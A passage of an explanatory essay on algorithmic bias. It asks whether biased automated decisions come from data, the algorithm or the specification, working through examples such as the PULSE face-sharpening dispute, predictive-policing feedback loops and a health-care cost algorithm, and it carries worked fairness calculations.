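# Do biased automated decisions come from the algorithm or from its specification, and what follows for auditing?

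## What do "algorithm", "specification" and "bias" mean in this dispute?

Algorithmic bias is unfair, systematic disadvantage to a group of people that arises when an organisation uses software to make or recommend decisions. Banks use such software to judge loan applications, hospitals use it to support diagnoses, and child-protection agencies use it to choose which families a social worker should visit. An automated decision system is the software together with the way the organisation uses it. Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which developers run a procedure that derives the decision rule from records of past cases instead of writing the rule by hand.

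When such a system treats one group worse than another, researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to the society that the records describe, others to the learning procedure, and others to the specification. The specification is the written or implied statement of what the system should do. It covers the system's purpose, the outcome it should predict, its inputs, the quantity it should maximise or minimise, its constraints and its conditions of use. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it is about what words mean, as a public quarrel in June 2020 illustrates.

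### The PULSE dispute

*PULSE* (2020), by Sachit Menon, Alexandru Damian and colleagues at Duke University, presents a program of the same name that sharpens photographs of faces. The program searches the output of a face generator for a sharp picture that would match the small, blurred original when shrunk. Many different faces would match, so the program invents detail rather than recovering it. The generator was StyleGAN, which researchers at Nvidia had trained on portraits from the photo site Flickr. On 20 June 2020, a day after a programmer posted a public demonstration, a Twitter user entered a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama and got back a white man. VentureBeat described other results in which Samuel L. Jackson had blond hair and Muhammad Ali was white. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) reported that PULSE altered the apparent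 race of 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces.

According to Synced (2020), the argument began when Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, tweeted that the Obama image showed the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the generator had been trained mainly on white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient preserved her reply and much of the exchange.

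LeCun then said that he had never meant data was the only source. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the design of the features (the input variables), the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. But he held that data had become the main cause, because modern networks work from raw inputs rather than features that engineers design by hand. He thought the efficient remedy was to equalise how often each category of person appears during training. One researcher replied that equalising these frequencies was also an algorithmic choice.

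Gebru's objection also went beyond statistics, at least as Loukides (2020) reads it in *Power, Harms, and Data*. People pixelate faces to protect someone's identity. A version of PULSE that worked equally well for every group would undo that protection equally for all of them, and changing the training pictures does not address whether anyone should build it.

Later experiments on the narrower question partly support each side. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) trained several sharpening methods, including PULSE, first on a skewed collection of faces and then on a balanced one. With balanced data, the results matched the originals better across all races, much as LeCun would have predicted. With skewed data, every method lightened the skin of under-represented groups, but judging by eye, some did so more than others, and PULSE was among the worst. Since the methods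 were trained on the same data, any difference in severity must come from something else.

LeCun's wording hints at what it might be. He said that a dataset of *mainly* white people made *everyone* look white, but the step from "mainly" to "everyone" is not in the data. Suppose that, among the sharp faces compatible with a blurred image, the generator gives white faces a probability of 80%. A method that always returns the most likely kind of face will return a white face every time, while one that draws at random according to the probabilities will do so 80% of the time. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) advocated posterior sampling, a method of the second kind, and showed its reconstructions of Obama beside those of PULSE.

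### Three things that people call an algorithm

LeCun's critics and defenders often disagreed without contradicting each other, partly because "algorithm" has at least three meanings, which Stinson (2025) separates in *Fuck the Algorithm*. The narrowest is a piece of mathematics or logic. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos used the word this way when he wrote in 2020 that learning algorithms can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b. The widest is a whole computer system in social use. The title of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in 2019, uses "algorithmic" in this sense, since the bill's text is about automated decision systems. The usual meaning in computer science falls between these two and is a finite set of well-defined rules for solving a particular problem.

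Domingos's statement is obviously true of formulas, and it is nearly as obvious that a police force's facial recognition system can be biased. Someone who thinks the claim about facial recognition is about formulas will find it silly, and someone who thinks Domingos is talking about police systems will find his statement dishonest. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) follow this confusion to its logical conclusion in *The Technology of Outrage*. Many AI researchers hold that people are algorithms, and many also say that algorithms cannot be biased. Together, these views imply that people cannot be biased, which nobody believes.

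Stinson uses "algorithm" in the middle sense, a rule attached to a task, and her main example involves no machine learning. In the 2020/21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area sorted online pupils into virtual classes alphabetically by surname. The boards hired teachers late, and classes at the end of the alphabet got theirs last. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks after the others. In US census figures from 2000, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. Because these figures are American, they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it in the Canadian case. Stinson also once supervised an examination in a hall that held the Z section of a large mathematics course, about 80 students, all but one of them Asian. Alphabetical sorting did no harm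 there because the hall had the same desks, light and paper as the others.

The example is hard to reconcile with the view that bias comes from data, since the list of names was accurate and had no errors to correct. It is less clear whether it shows that an *algorithm* can be biased, because the sort worked correctly. The damage came from using the same order to form classes and to decide which of them got a teacher first. The boards could have kept the alphabetical classes and staffed them in random order. The fault was in how the task was stated, so it is at least as natural to call it a fault of specification as a fault of the algorithm.

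In machine learning, "algorithm" can mean either the learning procedure or the model it produces. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, explain that developers usually apply a learning algorithm to a dataset to obtain a model, which then scores new cases. They observe that discussions of algorithmic bias are nearly always about the model. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors call the learning procedure the "trainer" and the resulting model the "screener". The same trainer, run on different records, yields different screeners. LeCun's claim is most plausible when applied to trainers. He wrote that choosing one standard type of model over another will not by itself bias a system against people of certain types. The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputed even that in 2021. Whoever is right about trainers, the screener that scores people can still be biased.

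### One hiring system, step by step

An invented retailer wants help choosing whom to interview for its call centre. Its purpose is to find applicants who will do the job well. No record measures this directly, so the retailer needs a target, which is an outcome that it can measure and a model can predict. It chooses whether an employee stayed for twelve months. That target is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the retailer cares about. The data are five years of personnel files, and the retailer decides which parts the model may use as inputs, such as work history, a typing test and the length of the commute. It asks for the lowest possible average error. The learning procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until the error stops falling. The resulting model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. The retailer sets a threshold of 0.6. Recruiters interview the applicants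 above it, and nobody looks at the rest.

The specification includes the purpose, the target, the permitted inputs, the objective, the threshold and the rule about what recruiters do with the scores, even if no one at the retailer wrote them down. If a developer left a software library's default objective in place, that default became part of the specification. The decision to train on those five years and that workforce is also part of it, because it is a choice about the task. The personnel files themselves are not, because they record what past employees and their managers did. The learning procedure and the finished model are also outside the specification, since the procedure is the means of carrying out the task and the model is the product. Verifying the system means showing that it meets its specification, so an auditor has to find out what these choices were first.

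The objective function, the quantity that the learning procedure minimises or maximises, sits on the border, and much of the dispute over "algorithm or specification" comes down to which side of the border it falls on. Suppose that 90% of the retailer's past employees belong to group A and 10% to group B, and write E_A and E_B for the model's average error within each group. Asking for the lowest average error overall means minimising

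0.9 × E_A + 0.1 × E_B

so that a one-point improvement for group A counts nine times as much as a one-point improvement for group B. The retailer could ask instead for the smallest possible value of whichever error is larger, E_A or E_B. The files would be the same and the search method could be nearly the same, yet the two requests would usually produce different models.

Several writers treat the choice of objective function as part of the algorithm. Stinson classes YouTube's decision to optimise its recommendations for engagement, meaning clicks and viewing time, as "algorithm design", and counts it as evidence that algorithms themselves can be biased. Bridewell and colleagues list objective functions among the built-in assumptions of learning algorithms. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science discusses them under model training, and notes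 that a function which weighs all errors equally may favour the majority when the data are unbalanced. Fazelpour and Danks also discuss the objective under modelling, apart from what they call problem specification. But they also say that different values almost always lead to different objective functions, and that developers often leave the choice to the decision-makers who asked for the system. A choice that expresses the client's values, and that the client can make without reading any code, seems to be part of the specification rather than the algorithm.

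The second classification is more useful to an auditor, because people can state an objective, question it and replace it without changing the search method. But it conflicts with Stinson's vocabulary. If a model neglects a minority because it minimises average error, the fault lies in "the algorithm" in Stinson's vocabulary and in the specification under the second classification. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about the model and still give opposite answers about the source of its bias, so it is safer to name the component.

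### Disparity, bias and where bias comes from

"Bias" is even more ambiguous than "algorithm". In the broad definition that Fazelpour and Danks use, it is systematic deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, legal or moral. A model that faithfully reproduces the record of a racist institution has no statistical bias relative to that record, but it may be morally biased for that reason. In machine learning, "inductive bias" also refers to the assumptions that let a procedure generalise beyond the cases it has seen. For example, a procedure that can fit only straight lines will fit a curve badly however many points it gets. Some replies to LeCun concerned this technical sense, and he answered that he had meant the everyday one.

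A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors. It may have a good explanation, so it is not necessarily a bias in the moral sense. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose counting a disparity as discrimination when it lacks a justification, for instance when an employer's decisions favour members of one group over similarly qualified members of another. Their measure requires a prior judgement about what makes two applicants similarly qualified, but it does not depend on anyone's intent or on whether the decision-maker considered group membership.

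The most widely used classification of moral bias in software is older than the current technology. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), sorted it by origin into three kinds:

- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who build the system, and usually predates the system. At the invented retailer, past managers may have made life so unpleasant for some employees that they left within the year.
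- Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology and from the effort to put human matters into a form that a computer can handle. The retailer turned "good employee" into a yes-or-no question about twelve months.
- Emergent bias appears in use, after the design is finished, when users or circumstances differ from what the designers expected. The retailer might start using the call-centre scores to choose warehouse staff.

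*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) applies the scheme to machine learning and identifies four places where technical bias enters: the measurement of the inputs, the choice of features and model type, the labels that stand in for the true outcome, and the objective. In the retailer's case, most of these are specification choices, so showing that a bias is technical does not establish whether the learning procedure or the specification is at fault.

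Real cases of bias do not always fit a single category. Stinson gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected potholes as people drove and reported them to a system for allocating road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy districts, so more reports came from there. One can classify this bias as pre-existing (phone ownership was unequal), technical (the app relied on a certain kind of phone) or emergent (the actual users differed from the expected ones), and the facts do not favor one label over the others.

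### Location and responsibility

Stinson proposes splitting the question behind the usual talk of "biased data, biased people or biased algorithms" into two. The first is where in the system the bias sits, which could be the selection of the problem, the data, the design, the model or the use. The second is who, if anyone, is to blame. Answering one does not answer the other, because a skewed dataset may be the work of careless people or of careful people with few options, and programmers with good intentions can produce a biased model.

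For PULSE, we need to ask both where the bias came from and who should have prevented it. A report from The Register in the AI Incident Database traces the whitening to StyleGAN, which mostly generated white faces for PULSE to choose from. Menon and Damian told The Register that they hadn't known this because they had tested their tool on a different set of pictures. This partly explains where the bias came from, but leaves open whether Nvidia should have trained StyleGAN on a broader set of faces or the Duke team should have checked a component it took from elsewhere. On the Duke team's responsibility, it helps to use a distinction Stinson borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that one ought to have noticed. Nobody has suggested that the Duke team was reckless,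 but one could argue that it was negligent, since research from 2018 had already shown that commercial face-analysis systems did much worse on darker-skinned women.

Part of the argument in June 2020 arose because people confused the question of where the bias came from with the question of who was responsible for it. LeCun was mostly addressing the first. The computer scientist Charles Isbell replied that this framing moves responsibility away from the designer. Another commenter replied that the researchers had made dozens of decisions between the idea and the publication, any of which could have led to a better result. Both replies can be right even if LeCun was also right about where the whitening came from.

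### Four rates

Claims about disparity need numbers, and four are common in the literature. Suppose the retailer's system scores 100 applicants from each of two groups. Suppose also that someone knows which applicants would have stayed a year, though in practice no one ever does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, would stay | 40 | 20 |
| Selected, would leave | 10 | 15 |
| Rejected, would stay | 10 | 5 |
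| Rejected, would leave | 40 | 60 |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 35% |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 20% |
| **Precision** | 80% | 57% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects (50 of 100 in group A, 35 of 100 in group B). The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher, here 0.70. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would leave whom the system selects (10 of 50 in group A, 15 of 75 in group B). The false negative rate is the share of applicants who would stay whom the system rejects (10 of 50 in group A, 5 of 25 in group B). Precision is the share of selected applicants who would stay (40 of 50 in group A, 20 of 35 in group B).

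A critic who compares selection rates will say that the system disadvantages group B, while a defender who compares the two error rates will say that it treats the groups identically. Both are calculating correctly, but they reach different conclusions because the groups have different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is true. Here, 50 in 100 applicants from group A would stay, compared with 25 in 100 from group B. The table doesn't show why the base rates differ, which might have to do with the applicants or with how the call centre treats them.

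Which error matters depends on what a "positive" is. In hiring, a positive is an interview, so a false negative harms the applicant. In a system that predicts reoffending, a positive is a warning, and someone may go to prison because of a false positive.

An outsider also needs different information to calculate these rates. Selection rates require only the decisions and each applicant's group. Precision requires waiting a year to see who stays. The two error rates require knowing whether the rejected applicants would have stayed, which is unknown because the retailer never employed them.

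## How much of a biased outcome was already in society and its records?

The two groups in the retailer's table have different base rates, so even a model that picked exactly the people who would stay would select twice as many applicants from group A as from group B. Researchers who think automated systems mostly pass on existing inequality start from cases like this, where the difference exists before anyone writes software.

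### Prediction as a mirror

In American criminal courts, risk-assessment software estimates the chance that police will arrest a defendant again, and judges use the estimate when they set bail or pass sentence. The law professor Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that the racial inequality in these estimates comes from the nature of prediction, not from the inputs or any particular algorithm. She compares prediction to a mirror because it finds patterns in the past and projects them forward. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will have the same imbalance.

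Mayson calculates that the arrest rate of Black Americans in 2017 was at least twice that of white Americans for every category of crime except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. But arrest rates are not crime rates, since police made an arrest that year for only 45.6% of the violent offences and 17.6% of the property offences they knew about.

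Mayson gives two possible explanations for a disparity in arrests. Police may arrest one group more often for the same conduct, as they have with marijuana, which Black and white Americans use at about the same rate. Alternatively, the groups may commit a particular crime at different rates. Mayson attributes such differences to social and economic divisions, not to any innate propensity. White men, for instance, commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they hold most senior jobs in finance.

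On either explanation, the inequality existed before the software. A judge who forecasts by intuition also relies on the past, so Mayson expects that abolishing the software would leave the disparity in place and make it harder to see, though she does not measure this. If she is right, much of the blame placed on algorithms belongs elsewhere.

Her argument also gives the specification a larger role than the mirror metaphor suggests. She calls the target "the key to racial disparity in prediction". In the same society, a tool that predicts arrest for any offence will reproduce the racial skew in marijuana arrests, while one that predicts arrest for murder will not.

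### Splitting a gap into three parts

Mayson's two explanations correspond to two terms in an equation. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, borrow a kind of accounting that economists use for wage gaps and apply it to the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. They begin with a single person, for whom

measured outcome = outcome of interest + measurement error

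At the retailer, the first is staying twelve months and the second is doing the job well. Averaging over a group gives the group's true rate, T, plus its average measurement error, M. The model then misses the group's measured average by some amount, which is the estimation error, e. The average prediction, P, for each group is therefore

P = T + M + e

Writing this once for group A and once for group B, and subtracting, gives

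P_A − P_B = (T_A − T_B) + (M_A − M_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The gap between two groups' predictions is the sum of their differences in base rate, measurement error and estimation error. Suppose, with new figures for the retailer, that 60% of group A and 55% of group B would do the job well. Staying for a year accurately indicates good performance in group A. In group B, 8% do the job well but leave early because of how their managers treat them, so the personnel files understate the group's rate of good performance by 8 percentage points. The model overestimates group A's recorded rate by 1 point and, because it has few examples of group B, underestimates that group's recorded rate by 3 points.

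| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Measurement error | 0 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Estimation error | +0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| **Average prediction** | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

So 0.17 = 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.04. Rambachan and colleagues attribute the base-rate difference to the social and economic context. Changing the model will not remove it, so a government that wants to reduce it has to act earlier, for example on schooling. Better training data and a better proxy can reduce the other two terms.

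How much of the gap was "already in society" depends on whether the measurement difference counts. The base-rate difference alone is 0.05 out of 0.17, or 29%. Adding the measurement difference, on the grounds that hostile managers are part of society too, brings the total to 0.13 out of 0.17, or 76%. Both answers are reasonable because the files would not understate group B without the hostility, but the hostility enters the predictions only because the retailer chose twelve months' employment as its target. If it had chosen the share of callers' problems that each employee solved, the measurement difference might have been close to zero even with equally hostile managers. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of a health-care algorithm that predicted what patients would cost instead of how sick they were.

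The equation is hard to apply using the retailer's files alone. They show that 60% of group A and 47% of group B stayed, but not how much of the 13-percentage-point difference is a difference in ability and how much is mismeasurement. Separating the two requires a second measure of good work that the managers' behaviour does not affect. The courts have the same problem, because Mayson's two explanations of unequal arrests would produce identical arrest records.

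### An experiment with 400 engineers

An experiment can address whether the people who build a model matter as much as the data they receive. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict how well people would do on a mathematics test from the biographical details in a job application. About four-fifths of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The training data came from an international survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in the training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

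The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four arms:

- One group received training data with realistic gaps in who was included.
- A second group received data without those gaps.
- A third group received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth group received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

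The researchers knew everyone's real test score, so they could check the predictions directly. They also submitted pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

Biased training data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers with good data worked longer and responded more to bonuses. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic, but had little effect on bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice and wrote worse programs than engineers who had only the reminder.

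Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of unconscious gender associations wrote less biased programs. But they found that two men's errors tended to coincide, so averaging a man's program with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's.

This is good evidence against the idea that algorithmic bias is mainly programmers' prejudice written into code. It is weaker evidence about society, because the flaw in the experiment's "biased data" was in who the sample included. The conference abstract of *Biased Programmers?* calls it a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fitted common expectations about who is good at mathematics. Every arm used the same kind of test score, and the engineers had to predict scores for the same population. In the three-part equation, the flawed sample affected estimation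 error, and the experiment did not vary the base rates or the measurement of the outcome.

The experiment also had every engineer predict the same target for the same purpose, so it compared the effects of data and programmers but could not show what a different specification would have done. In a company, someone decides which records to train on. The researchers made that decision for the engineers, so the finding that data mattered most partly reflects how much that decision matters.

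### Patrols that create their own evidence

Besides passing inequality on, software can increase it when its output influences the records it later learns from. The best-studied example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can send patrols there.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, people used drugs at a fairly even rate across the city. But in police records, two areas with largely non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

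Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm that PredPol, a large American vendor, had published. Like a forecast of earthquake aftershocks, it gives each area a background rate of crime and raises the forecast there after every recorded incident, with an effect that fades over time. They used it with Oakland's records to find which parts of the city it would have marked for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. PredPol defended its product by saying that the algorithm uses no data on race (The Markup, 2021), but the disparity in this simulation arose without such data.

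Up to this point the simulation had assumed that extra patrols find no extra crime, so it contained no feedback. Lum and Isaac next assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted areas and the rest of the city then kept growing.

The 20% was an assumption, and the study used none of the forecasts that PredPol sold to police departments. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent check. About 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Her better answer is that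 the feedback doesn't depend on where drug users live. If officers find more crime where the software sends them, even records that are representative at first will become unrepresentative.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved this for a simplified police precinct with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. Their model is an urn:

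1. The urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the incidents already on file.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to the neighbourhood of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise nothing changes.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the officer should divide the time equally, but the urn does not tend towards an equal mix. Its long-run mix is random, with a distribution that depends only on the balls it started with. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share of red between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black, the mix will almost certainly stay within a few points of 62% red for ever, so further patrolling will not correct the historical imbalance.

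Now suppose the chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10% in A and 11% in B. Starting from equal numbers of balls, B will receive about 52.4% of the new ones, which matches its share of the crime. But once B holds 52.4% of the urn, the officer goes there more often, and B's share of new balls rises to 54.8%. Its share of new balls is always a little higher than its share of the balls already there, so the mix keeps moving until nearly every ball is black. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the officer ends up in B all the time. In this case the officer does end up in the neighbourhood with more crime, whatever the starting numbers, but a difference of one percentage point is enough to end visits to the other neighbourhood.

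They repeated the exercise with Lum and Isaac's figures for the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, and gradually removed old balls from the urn because PredPol uses only recent data. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have put 56.7% of the force in the first area, but the urn model put 100% there.

Residents' calls to the police reduce the problem, because people can report crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. When reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the urn model still converges on the wrong figure, but a much closer one. For the two Oakland areas, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60% for the first, when the correct figure is 56.7%. However, in year-long simulations with both kinds of data, PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

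The proposed remedy is to discard some of the data. If the officer spends 90% of days in A and 10% in B, the department should discard 90% of the incidents that the officer discovers in A and 10% of those in B. The expected number of new balls then depends on the crime rates alone, and the urn settles on the right mix. Applying the same filter to PredPol's inputs brought its forecasts close to the correct rates without any change to the program. The remedy requires that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is, so it may fail where they are quicker to stop people in one neighbourhood than in another.

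That assumption also makes the urn useful for identifying causes. The officer in the model has no prejudice, and every incident on file really happened. The initial difference grows because the department treats a count of incidents as a measure of crime, even though the count also depends on where the software sends the patrol. The starting numbers come from society, but the growth comes from the department's rule for using its own records, which is part of the specification.

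Policing is one of several settings in which decisions alter later data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops by the part of the process that the decision affects. Non-native speakers stop using a speech recogniser that works badly for them, so its later training data contain even fewer of them. A bank that charges a risky borrower more interest makes the default it predicted more likely. The paper stresses that loops can also leave a bias unchanged or reduce it.

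Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that social and transport networks already reflect old divisions, and that software optimising only for accuracy or efficiency on such a network can direct still more attention to places and people that are already prominent. Ferrara attributes the resulting inequality to the network and the software's objective together.

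### When human prejudice produces a favourable model

Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model can treat a group better when the people behind the records were more prejudiced against that group. The slogan "bias in, bias out" suggests the reverse.

Their main example is a police search. Black and white pedestrians each divide equally into three kinds, with a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of carrying contraband. Officers can tell the kinds apart by behaviour, but a model cannot, because behaviour is not in the records. Officers search white pedestrians whose chance is at least 40%, but they are prejudiced against Black pedestrians and search them at 20% or more. They find contraband on 50% of the white people they search and 40% of the Black people, because the searches of Black people include those of the 30% kind. A model that learns from these searches will rate Black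 pedestrians as *less* risky. If the officers were even more prejudiced and searched every Black pedestrian, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians would fall to 30%.

The general proof follows the same steps. Officers search anyone whose risk exceeds a threshold, and prejudice lowers the threshold for one group. Lowering the threshold adds lower-risk people to those searched, so the average risk of those searched falls or stays the same. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It also occurs when prejudice leads to fewer records. If a manager hires Black applicants only when they are outstanding, the records will show Black employees performing unusually well, and a model trained on those records will favour Black applicants.

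For the result to hold, the outcome must be on record only for people whom the decision-maker selected, the prejudice must take the form of a different threshold, and the decision-maker must use relevant information that the model lacks. The recorded outcome must also be accurate, so the result does not cover cases where officers plant evidence. In the basic version, the model can use race as an input. If it cannot, and the other inputs do not reveal race, the effect may be in either direction.

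Above all, the developers must train the model to predict the outcome itself, using only the people for whom it is known. Rambachan and Roth show that two other common choices restore "bias in, bias out". One is to predict whether the officer searched someone. The other is to predict whether a search found contraband, with everyone whom the police did not search counted as carrying nothing. In the example, the three targets give these average predictions:

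| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 50% | 40% |
| Being searched | 33% | 67% |
| Contraband found, with the unsearched counted as clean | 17% | 27% |

The true rate is 30% for both groups, so none of the three is right. The pedestrians and the prejudice are the same in every row, but the model favours Black pedestrians in the first row and disadvantages them in the other two.

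Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and deleted some of the searches to simulate police forces with different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated force became more prejudiced, fewer Black people fell into the riskier half under the first target, and more did under the other two. Because the researchers designed the simulated prejudice to match their theory, the result shows that the effect can be sizeable in realistic data, but not how often real prejudice takes that form. A model that shows a reversal can still be unfair, because the claim is only that, other things equal, the group would have fared worse under a model trained on the records of unprejudiced officers.

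This result is consistent with the urn, where unequal police attention harmed the neighbourhood that received more of it. The two models learn from different quantities. The urn learns from the *number* of incidents, so a neighbourhood that no officer visits adds none and is treated as if it were clean. A model that learned the number of incidents *per visit* would estimate 10% in A and 11% in B, as long as the officer sometimes went to both. Ensign and colleagues' remedy of discarding incidents in proportion to patrols in effect turns counts back into rates.

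### People who learn from biased systems

Records also change when people adjust their judgement to the software's. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a small error from people to software and back. Fifty volunteers saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but the volunteers chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers amplified the error, choosing "sad" 65% of the time.

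New volunteers then did the task, seeing the network's answer after each of their own first judgements. They had chosen "sad" about half the time before this, and did so in 51% of cases in the first block of trials with the network and 61% in the last. They made these judgements *before* they saw the network's answer for that array, so they had absorbed its tendency and were not merely deferring to it. When people took the network's place in the chain, the error did not grow. When volunteers still saw the network's answers but were told they came from another person, the error grew, but by less, which suggests that part of the effect comes from how people regard AI. The task has no social stakes, but that allowed Glickman and Sharot to know the right answer exactly, which is rarely possible in hiring or policing.

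Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, people who worked without AI or with a neutral version chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. People who received moderately biased recommendations matched the bias, whichever group it favoured. When the bias was severe, people followed it only slightly less. Wilson and colleagues also report that people with a low opinion of the AI's advice could still be influenced by it. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the likelihood of choosing candidates who went against racial stereotypes about high- and low-status jobs by up to 13%.

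The recommendations in that experiment were artificial, but real models can show the same kind of bias. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested some existing language models on résumés and found substantial racial and gender discrimination, with Black men faring especially badly. Human review is a common safeguard against such bias, but the reviewers in the hiring experiment, who showed no racial preference when deciding on their own, adopted most of the software's preference.

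When recruiters follow biased software, their choices would go on file as human decisions. Rambachan and Roth note that developers often train hiring software to predict whom recruiters chose, a target that passes on bias. An employer who trained a new model on these recruiters' files would therefore train it to reproduce the earlier software's bias, and an auditor who looked only at the files would attribute that bias to human prejudice. Wilson and colleagues tested how software affects recruiters' choices, but it is still an inference that the bias then returns through training data.

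## Can the choice of what to predict, or a written rule, create the bias?

In the police-search example, which used invented pedestrians, changing the target reversed which group the model favoured, although the searches and the prejudice behind them stayed the same. The best evidence from a real system concerns the health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs, because researchers obtained its inputs, its scores and records of what later happened to the patients.

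### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get one. Ideally, the software would pick the patients the programme would help most. Because that is hard to estimate, developers assume that the sickest patients will benefit most and try to predict who they will be. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million Americans a year.

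Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one of the largest of these products at a large academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. The software computed a score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

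The stated aim was to find people with complex health needs, but the developers trained the model to predict the total cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. If the score had measured need equally well for both groups, patients with equal scores would have been about equally ill.

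To find out how many places this affected, the researchers simulated swaps between patients. If a white patient above the 97th percentile was healthier than a Black patient below it, they gave the place to the Black patient. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

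Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the software selected, so it selected them at a higher rate than white patients. Someone who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients. Their disadvantage appears only when selection is compared with how ill people were.

### Why an accurate model misallocated care

The model did well at predicting its target, cost. Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 in the following year, and white patients with that score cost $4,995. Among the 5% with the highest scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

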